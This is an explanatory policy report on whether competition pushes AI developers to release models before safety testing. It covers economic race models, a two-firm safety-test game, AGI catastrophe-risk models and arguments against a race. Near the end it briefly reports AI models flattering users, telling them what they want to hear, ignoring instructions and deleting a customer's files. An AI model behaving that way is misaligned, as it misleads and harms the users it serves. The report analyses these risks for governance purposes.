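# Is AI Deployment a Race? Competitive Pressure, Governance Capacity and the Timing of Regulation

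## What would make AI deployment a race

AI deployment is the release of an artificial intelligence system into everyday use by the company that built it. A small number of companies release more capable systems every few months, and people inside and outside those companies have long argued that competition pushes them to do so before they have tested the systems properly. This is usually called a "race". Other observers think AI companies compete mostly on price, quality and trust, so releasing a system a few weeks early gains them little. On another view, each company hurries only because it can't count on its rivals to slow down too. The disagreement matters for policy because a rule that slows every company would relieve them if they are stuck in a race, but would otherwise only delay them.

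### Release and adoption

"Deployment" covers two decisions, made by different people. Release is the decision of a developer such as OpenAI to make a model available to users, whether in a chat window, as a paid service that other companies connect to their software, or as a download. Adoption is the decision of a company, hospital or public agency to use an AI system in its own work, as when a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters.

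A release can happen in a day, but adoption often takes years. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking. Engineers developed it in 1949, but no major American steel producer installed one until 1964, and in 1968 the furnace accounted for only 12.2% of US steel capacity.

AI is spreading faster than that, though well behind the pace of releases. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the results up to October 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 40.7% had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United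 States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, so the gap between 40.7% and 69% is not surprising. Competition could hurry a model's developers without hurrying most of its buyers, so evidence about one group does not settle the question for the other.

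### The competitors in December 2026

Frontier developers build models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies that publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are behind them. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It overtook rivals including Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on one benchmark index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Amazon has since published the best American open-weight model, Ergo.

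The gaps between competing developers are small. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and one model each from OpenAI and Google 53. Index points are hard to interpret, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts a related index into days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be wider, since laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

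Rivals this close have reason to worry about delays. A six-week safety test would use up nearly half of a 93-day lead. But a lead that lasts three months at best may not be worth much. Its value depends on what a company can do with it in that time.

### How a race differs from ordinary competition

In this report, a race is competition in which much of the reward depends on arriving before rivals, so each firm gains by moving faster than it would without rivals. Two firms that want the same patent are racing, because the second to finish may get nothing. Two bakeries on the same street compete but aren't racing, because the one with better bread wins customers whether it perfected the recipe in March or in May.

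Whether AI deployment is a race depends on how exclusive the reward is. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it earns if it invests minus the profit it earns if it does not. If the first inventor can shut out the rest, a head start can be decisive. If several firms can profit from the same advance, each can reasonably expect a return even when they all work on it at once. In principle, AI models look more like the second case, since no patent stops Google from selling a chatbot just because OpenAI sold one first. An early developer could still make lasting gains in customers, data or capability, which economists call a first-mover advantage.

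Economists developed the theory of races around 1980, usually with patents as the prize. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) models *n* identical firms pursuing one discovery. Each firm makes an initial investment *x*, which gives it a success rate *h(x)*, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. The discovery arrives after 1/(*n* × *h(x)*) years on average. As more firms join, each invests less because its own chance of winning shrinks, but the discovery comes sooner because more firms are trying. Suppose a lone laboratory would need two years on average, while four competing laboratories, each with a smaller budget, would need three years apiece. The first of the four would still finish in nine months on average. An industry can therefore speed up without any firm working faster than it would alone, so a rising count of AI releases is weak evidence of a race.

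Loury also found that competing firms together spend too much, even when the prize equals the discovery's value to society, because each firm ignores how its effort lowers the others' chances of winning. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, similarly found that competition in research raises innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, and that a market may produce "excessively fast research". But in their analysis, competition in the sale of existing products lowered innovation relative to monopoly, so an increase in competition does not by itself predict haste.

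Loury's firms choose how much to spend, but a developer with a nearly finished model chooses when to release it, and here rivalry can hurry the individual firm. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses two firms that can each adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. In an invented example, the best month to go first is month 12, when the leader would earn 60 and the follower 40, and the leader earns 5 less for each month it moves earlier. If one firm plans on month 12, the other does better to go in month 11. The first firm then prefers month 10, and so on. The undercutting stops at month 8, when the leader earns 40, the same as the follower, and the advantage of going first is gone.

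Economists call this pre-emption, and it has limits. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that if the gain from pre-emption is small enough, it is stable for both firms to adopt late. Tsay (2012), in *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, later showed that their assumptions alone do not guarantee that a pre-emption equilibrium exists. In a model that Hoppe describes, neither firm knows whether the new technology works until one tries it, and the other can watch. When success is likely, the firms pre-empt each other. When the odds of success fall below a certain point, each would rather let the other go first, and both end up better off than in the race.

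How hard firms compete also depends on how close they are to each other. In several of the models that Gilbert surveys, firms compete hardest when they are level, and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, which lets the leader relax. But when discovery depends on luck, a firm that is behind can catch up, and in some simulations it spends more than the leader.

Much writing on AI races, including the formal models, assumes that they end when somebody wins, as patent races do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggested instead that AI development might be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and nobody ever wins for good. Companies would still have an incentive to hurry, especially while the gaps between them are small. They acknowledged that this argument needs at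 least a moderate first-mover advantage, which might not exist in AI because late entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes.

### Two firms and one safety test

A small example reduces these considerations to three quantities. Two developers have each finished a model but have not yet run a safety test on it. If both run the test and then release together, each earns 50. Either can instead skip the test and release early.

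A firm that skips the test incurs a cost of rushing, *L*, made up of legal liability, reputational damage and repairs. If only one firm skips the test, it gains business worth *a*, the gain from leading, and the firm that waits loses business worth *b*, the loss from trailing. If both skip it, they again release together, so neither firm gains or loses business, but both incur *L*. A firm therefore earns 50 + *a* − *L* if it rushes alone, 50 − *b* if it waits while its rival rushes, and 50 − *L* if both rush.

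Rushing is worthwhile against a rival that waits only if *a* is greater than *L*, and against a rival that rushes only if *b* is greater than *L*.

| *a* | *b* | *L* | Both wait | One rushes | Both rush | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 each | Rusher 60, other 30 | 40 each | Both rush |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 each | Rusher 45, other 45 | 40 each | Both wait |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 50 each | Rusher 45, other 30 | 40 each | Both wait, or both rush |

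With *a* and *b* at 20, a firm earns 10 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if the rival waits, and 40 instead of 30 if the rival rushes. So both rush and get 40, when they could have had 50 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. People call it a race to the bottom when rivals all cut safety in this way and end up worse off than if all had kept it. Good intentions do not help much, because a firm that is certain its rival will wait still earns 10 more by rushing.

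When *a* and *b* are both 5, there is no race. The two firms still compete, and one that moves early still takes customers from the other, but those customers are worth less than what the firm loses by rushing. Rushing leaves a firm 5 worse off whatever its rival does.

The mixed case, with *a* at 5 and *b* at 20, is an assurance game, in which each firm prefers to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a firm thinks its rival will rush with probability *p*, its expected gain from rushing is 5(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, against a cost of 10, so it rushes once *p* passes one third. A moderate suspicion can therefore start a race that neither firm wants.

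The firm that waits loses more than the firm that rushes gains when some of the lost customers go to a third supplier. Suppose an early release prompts the slower firm's customers to compare suppliers, and that firm loses business worth 20. Business worth 5 goes to the firm that rushed, and the other 15 goes to a third supplier, perhaps one that hosts a cheap open-weight model. If an early release instead mostly attracts people who had never bought an AI product, the rushing firm's gain, *a*, may be 20 and the waiting firm's loss, *b*, only 5. Then one firm rushes and the other is content to follow.

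The example assumes that the firms compete only once, are the same size, and learn nothing from each other's releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes such learning in a fuller model of release dates. More importantly, the payoffs are only those of the firms. Users may benefit from getting a model sooner, and outsiders may suffer if it is dangerous, but the table counts these effects only to the extent that they affect the firm through *L*.

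Firms probably escape the consequences of much of the harm they cause by rushing deployment. Askell and colleagues list what usually holds firms to account: customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that award damages, and regulators. Each can fail, and customers can hardly judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot refuse to pay for a risky one. Some of the harm also falls on people who bought nothing, much as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. Rushing can therefore be profitable for a firm even when the total damage far exceeds the total gain.

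### Governance capacity

Companies and governments can change all three quantities if they have the means. Governance capacity is the staff, skill, authority and access needed to test a system, decide on its use and enforce the decision. A company needs people who can find a model's faults and a decision-maker who can hold back a release when they do. A state needs officials who can examine a model, understand the results and act on them.

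Some of these ingredients can be present without the rest. In December 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors bring staff and skill, but the accord behind the deadlines does not supply authority. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that it is nonbinding. The task force that oversees the accord had begun work in October by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A reporting demand gives officials information, but they still need people who can tell a serious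 incident from a trivial one.

Governance capacity affects the two-firm example partly through the speed of testing. Suppose the safety test takes ten weeks and each week of head start is worth 2, so *a* and *b* are both 20, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If better tools and a larger team cut the test to four weeks, *a* and *b* fall to 8, below the cost of rushing, and both firms wait even without a ban on rushing. A regulator that has the power to demand tests but too few people to run them can have the opposite effect, because it creates a queue, and a longer queue makes evading the test more valuable.

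The other route is to change *L*, the expected cost of rushing. Suppose a firm that rushes faces a penalty of 50 if anyone finds out that it skipped the test, and the chance of that is one in five. *L* is then 10. If inspectors raise the chance to one in two, *L* becomes 25 and firms no longer gain by rushing. A smaller increase affects the two games very differently. If *L* rises from 10 to 15 in the prisoner's dilemma, both firms still rush but earn only 35 each. In the assurance game, the same increase means that a firm rushes only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to rush, up from one-third.

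The three positions on AI deployment rest on different views of how large these quantities are. People who call deployment a race believe that *a* and *b* both exceed *L*, while people who think firms compete mainly on other things believe that both fall short of it. If racing depends on what rivals expect of each other, *L* must lie above *a* and below *b*. The answer may differ across the industry. A few weeks' lead may be worth little for a coding tool that customers can replace in an afternoon, but a great deal for a hospital contract that runs for ten years.

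## The case that deployment is a race

People who call AI deployment a race argue that even a developer that understands and dislikes the dangers of its own product could hurry to release it, because waiting would mostly give business to a less careful rival. With two firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The strongest versions of the argument are mathematical models, but most of these describe a race to build very powerful AI rather than the release of products such as chatbots.

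### Why a team would cut its own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability score between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team earns 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

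Suppose that no team knows its own or any other team's capability. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain is ε × *s* × *e*/µ. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins. With *n* teams, its chance of winning is 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*). With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Extra teams increase the danger because each team is less likely to win, and its own risk-taking harms it only if it wins. Lower enmity reduces the danger. If *e* is 0.5, two teams take every precaution.

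Knowing more about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. For two teams with *e* at 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. AI developers are nearer to knowing both, since public benchmarks show roughly how far apart their models are.

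More teams can either raise or lower the risk, though. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. With µ at 5, skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, and the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3% because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to cut corners.

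Askell and colleagues moved the argument from abstract teams to companies that face customers, courts and regulators. When one company cuts its safety spending to go faster, the others cut theirs to keep up, and the cuts can continue until winning is barely worth it. Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that a company might even build a winning system it considered worse than no system, if it thought the alternative winner would be worse still.

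Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. On that account, a race to the bottom happens because the cost of rushing, *L*, is too low, not because of the technology itself, and mature industries have raised that cost.

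### More firms and a prize worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but slows the firm down.

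If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry shifts towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The incentive resembles the one in the older model. A firm benefits from the safety of its own AGI only if it finishes first. Each new rival makes that less likely and raises the chance that another firm will finish while it is still testing.

A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects a net loss even if it wins, but it races anyway. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the winner expects 40 − 60, or −20. A firm that loses to a rival expects −60, because it faces the same risk without any chance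 of the reward. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone else is going to build it, winning is 40 better than losing.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would also hit the firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate". This helps explain why AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about, which outsiders often take for hypocrisy. A firm above the critical number would welcome a rule that stopped everyone but would lose by stopping alone.

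Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. If it is below, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make the result less dangerous, but if it is above, the extra resources make the result more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry.

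Polborn's earlier solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reaches a different conclusion about how the danger changes with the number of firms. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the least restricted version determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. All players end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the player keenest to win. The benefit of loosening a little more is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four, because a small edge is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players. Two rivals are therefore the worst case if the players fear catastrophe much more than they value the prize. In both papers, a second competitor makes development more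 dangerous, but the results differ for a third. Together they support the case for a race more firmly than any recommendation to merge AI companies.

### The value of a month

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by modelling three developers going through a "takeoff period". The period starts with an AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that reaches the end of this period earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

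If a developer takes a month longer, safety research has more time, which makes every later model less dangerous, but the world also spends another month exposed to the models that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in accumulated hazard the value of a month. At the racing pace, an extra month reduces accumulated hazard by nearly 11% through added safety knowledge and increases it by a little under 3% through added exposure, so the value of a month is about 8.3%. These are percentages of accumulated hazard, not of the probability of catastrophe. Without any progress in safety research, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would slow down.

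A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month is worth more than what it loses by waiting. Under a common rule, all three developers release at the same time, so delay does not change their odds of winning the prize. They lose only by receiving their profits later, and Gan sets that loss at 0.25% a month.

Two forces raise that hurdle in a race. The first is the hazard externality. A developer that speeds up endangers three businesses but counts only the damage to its own, so a month's wait has to be worth three times as much, 0.75%, before it will wait. The second is the contest for the prize. A developer that is level with two rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a year's head start raises that to 55%. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle, bringing the total to about 8.3%.

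| Situation | What a month must be worth | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan reports all of these figures except the 37 months, which follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

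The main comparison is between 18 months under racing and 69 under a common rule. The share of the difference in risk that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the risk under the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33%, which leaves the contest to explain only 39% of the total difference. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed three times the weight, including its better odds of winning the prize.

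These numbers are illustrative, and the model partly assumes the racing speed it explains. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that choice. So the model is not evidence that real developers move at this speed. The model calculates the 69 months, but from the same inputs.

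The exercise's conclusions depend on how likely catastrophe is. If there is a 75% chance of catastrophe and developers still spend half their compute on research, impatience and the hazard externality cannot explain their behaviour, so something like the contest must explain it. At a 25% chance, the contest's share of the explanation drops to 69% or 20%, depending on the order in which the factors are considered, and averages 44%. Below about 12%, developers would spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those estimates should be higher if a fast takeoff is assumed, which the surveys do not do, but they are low enough to leave open whether rivalry is the main reason for haste.

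Gan also applies the model to the White House accord on safety controls and audits, which sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each developer gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits might still push developers to do more safety work. But if all three raised the share of compute they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share for research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Gan does not model how well the audits work, so the result does not show whether they would catch a dangerous AI model before release.

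### Launching at an expected loss

While Gan's developers choose how fast to build, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first appeared December 2025) deals with the decision to deploy. Suppose a launch costs 8 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each of two developers would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The first to launch gets the whole value of the AI, *V*, if the launch is safe, so it expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 8. The other developer gets no share of the market but still has a 20% chance of losing 100, so it expects −20.

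The expected loss from a catastrophe, −20, is on both sides, so it cancels out. Launching first beats waiting for the rival to launch when *V* exceeds 10, but the launch is worth making on its own merits only when *V* exceeds 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", in which each developer would rather launch at an expected loss than let the other do it. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, the upper limit rises to 60 and the lower one stays at 10. A worse catastrophe therefore deters neither developer and widens the range in which both would launch at an expected loss.

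Good intentions can add to the pressure to launch first. If a developer thinks its own launch is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%, it sees a further benefit in going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This benefit equals a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. In the example that is 10, more than the cost of launching, so the developer would launch an AI with no commercial value just to keep its rival from going first. Both developers will hurry if each believes it is the safer one.

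### Slowing down alone

The models differ sharply in what a firm achieves by slowing down on its own. In Polborn's, it achieves nothing because the least careful player determines the danger. A lone cautious player lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. Slowing down alone also achieves nothing in Tan's model if the rival is just as likely to launch safely.

Gan finds that restraint by one developer helps, but only partly. When one of three developers cuts research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The benefit is smaller mostly because the other two keep racing for a prize they are now more likely to win. They might even speed up. With three developers, rivals slow in response to a small act of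 restraint only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a developer's business. In Gan's baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so small acts of restraint get no response.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A slower rival is less likely to finish while a firm is still testing, so the firm gives up less by testing. The commitment must be credible because a competitor that expects the cautious firm to abandon its promise under pressure has no reason to slow down.

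Armstrong and colleagues did not work out what happens when one of two teams commits to total safety, but we can calculate it from their equations. With *e* and µ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the other team does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win two times in three while staying fairly safe. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, compared with zero if both teams were fully safe.

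Lone restraint therefore achieves between none and three-quarters of the possible benefit. It does best when only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster and a large lead eases the pressure on the winner. It does worst when any developer can cause the catastrophe, because the cautious firm then controls only its own share of the risk. Powerful AI in the hands of several companies looks more like the second situation, which favours a common rule. In Gan's model, even a promise by every firm would not replace that rule. At the agreed speed, another month of delay is worth 0.25% to the group, but a developer acting for itself would need 8.3% to justify waiting. Each developer would therefore break the promise unless someone enforced it.

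### Where the argument could fail

In all these models, the race depends on a large reward for arriving first. In Gan's model, racing developers cut research from 50% of compute to 8% if a head start counts for half as much in the contest. In Tan's example, the value of *V* that triggers a launch doubles from 10 to 20 if the second developer keeps a quarter of the market. If the two share the market equally, neither has any reason to go first. Gan finds that if developers publish every advance in capability immediately, none can get ahead and each one's research endangers all of them equally, so they voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave much of the research private.

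The claim that the winner of a race gains a large prize is easiest to defend for AGI. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows until followers cannot catch up, because capable AI is used more widely and wider use funds better AI. But RAND's model compares blocs of countries, and a bloc can hold a lead that no single company inside it holds. An argument about AGI also does not readily extend to ordinary releases. A developer could race to build the most capable model and still test each version for an extra month before selling it, provided the delay did not leave it short of money or data for the next one. Market evidence on first-mover advantage therefore matters more to the case for a deployment race than refinements to theoretical models of the race.

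The models also assume that the harm falls on everyone, including careful firms. In the two-firm example, waiting could be worthwhile because only a firm that rushed bore *L*. A shared catastrophe removes that difference. Such catastrophes are rarer than the ordinary damage from a rushed release. If a coding tool deletes a customer's files, for example, its maker pays and the rival may gain the customer.

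Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, and the specialists gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That estimate fell to 10% or less when they assumed practical safeguards, while five other risks stayed above 10%. Because the survey defined this risk as harm from an AI "race", the ratings show how much experts fear racing but cannot show that developers are racing.

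Shared harm does not guarantee a race either. In Tan's model, a developer that waits can be sure its rival will launch, so the catastrophe does not affect its choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed and watch each other. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low and may either race or hold back together if it is moderate, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high. A firm that continued after its rival paused would create the danger and lose its own profits in the disaster. So a greater danger can restrain both firms, the opposite of Tan's result. The results differ because a firm in this model can expect its rival to stop if it does.

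The remaining assumption is that safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues draw both from one budget. Making safety research more productive would not necessarily end the race. In Gan's model, making it 25% more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the pace of development stays the same. But developers respond by going faster, raising research from 50% of compute to 61%, and the chance ends up at 66%.

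That result still assumes that customers never pay for safety. In Gan's analysis, developers earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, so the reliability of their models cannot affect sales. But some safety work directly improves the product. A company that stops its model from ignoring instructions or inventing facts makes it safer and easier to sell, and may lose no time against its rivals if they have to fix the same faults before anyone will buy their models.

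## The case that firms compete on more than speed

The theory of racing depends on a large reward for arriving first. Some scholars doubt that AI companies can win such a reward, because rivals soon copy an advance, customers can switch suppliers, and speed is only one of the things customers pay for. In the two-firm example, they would say that the gain from leading, *a*, and the loss from trailing, *b*, are too small to justify skipping a test.

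### A contest without a finish line

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) is mainly about governments. It responds to American politicians who oppose AI regulation because they think it would let China win. Arbel and Tokson argue that the space race had a clear end but competition in military AI does not, since each side keeps adding capabilities that the other soon matches. A country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer or disable its rival, and few people who talk about winning the race mean that.

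This argument does not transfer directly to companies, which can lose permanently by going bankrupt or selling themselves to a competitor. Arbel and Tokson separately claim that leading in AI will not bring lasting economic dominance.

The two contests affect each other, though. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI firms cite national security to argue that moving months faster is worth more than any reduction in risk from oversight. Arbel and Tokson think companies would still compete without this policy but would take time to test their systems, "if only to avoid liability". A government that weakens its rules to beat another country lowers the cost of rushing, *L*, so firms may hurry even if the market rewards speed no more than before.

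Firms can race without a finish line. In the perpetual race that Askell and colleagues describe, firms hurry because each temporary lead is profitable. AGI might also serve as a finish line, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. So the case against a race depends more on how long a lead lasts and how much it earns than on whether the race has an end.

### Knowledge that leaks

Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI don't last long because knowledge spreads between firms. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers also copy one another through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

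A release can help rivals even when the developer keeps its methods secret. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. But the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies spread slowly. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and skills that are hard to write down.

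Leaks make a lead less valuable, but their effect on release dates depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a new capability earns its developer $10 million a month until a rival matches it. If rivals need four months to copy the released model, the developer earns $40 million whether it releases now or after a month of testing. If rivals are developing the same capability independently and will finish in four months anyway, a month of testing reduces the total to $30 million. Developers therefore have much more reason to hurry when close rivals are working independently than when rivals are copying. The leading developers are close enough to one another for both to matter.

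### Why a leader may not become a monopolist

An early lead would be worth far more if it grew into a monopoly. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also saw monopoly or oligopoly in parts of the AI supply chain. There are two main reasons to expect such concentration. First, training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, which favours a single large supplier. Second, a popular model collects more data from its users, which could improve it and attract more users.

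*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects both reasons. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained a much stronger one, V3, for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes research costs. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. Performance also rises slowly with spending, so a follower with a much smaller budget can offer a model that is nearly as good.

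Goldstein and Salib argue that user data no longer drives progress. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. This depends more on engineers who can design good problems than on millions of users. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o began flattering people. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models learn physical trades, such as an electrician's work, by guiding people through them.

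Companies can protect a lead in other ways. Gans points out in *Is market power in AI inevitable?* that an inferior AI can be hard to dislodge if its owner has built it into a platform with strong network effects, which make the platform more valuable as more people use it. That would help a company with an established platform, even if another company released its model first.

But a market can avoid monopoly and still be a race. Goldstein and Salib argue that frontier companies may earn unusually high profits for a few months, until cheaper followers take those profits away and the leaders have to innovate again. They welcome this cycle as a spur to progress, but it also closely resembles the perpetual race. Their argument counts against a permanent prize but not against a series of small ones, and whether those prizes exceed *L* is an empirical question.

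### What else customers want

Arbel and Tokson's last argument is that users do not all choose the most capable model, because they also care about cost, latency (how long a model takes to respond), style, reliability and how much a model can do unsupervised. This helps Chinese developers compete, because limited computing power has pushed them to make efficient models. Goldstein and Salib add that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and that a customer may pay for both if one is better at mathematics and the other at writing code. A developer whose customers value such differences loses less when a rival releases first.

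Arbel and Tokson also suggest that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and switch to whichever is cheaper or more convenient. This is in tension with the idea that customers have distinct tastes. If models are interchangeable, an early release wins customers quickly but loses them just as quickly, whereas if tastes differ, it wins fewer customers but may keep them. Both possibilities limit the value of a lead, but even a few weeks' delay is riskier for a developer whose customers switch easily.

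Competition on price can also hurry releases. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Because price cuts can come with new models, a developer that wants to undercut its rivals may need to release its next model quickly.

Firms that compete on something other than speed do not necessarily compete on safety. One commenter in the survey by Saeri and colleagues blames competitive dynamics for chatbots that keep users engaged by telling them whatever they want to hear. A company could spend months perfecting such a chatbot and still release something harmful.

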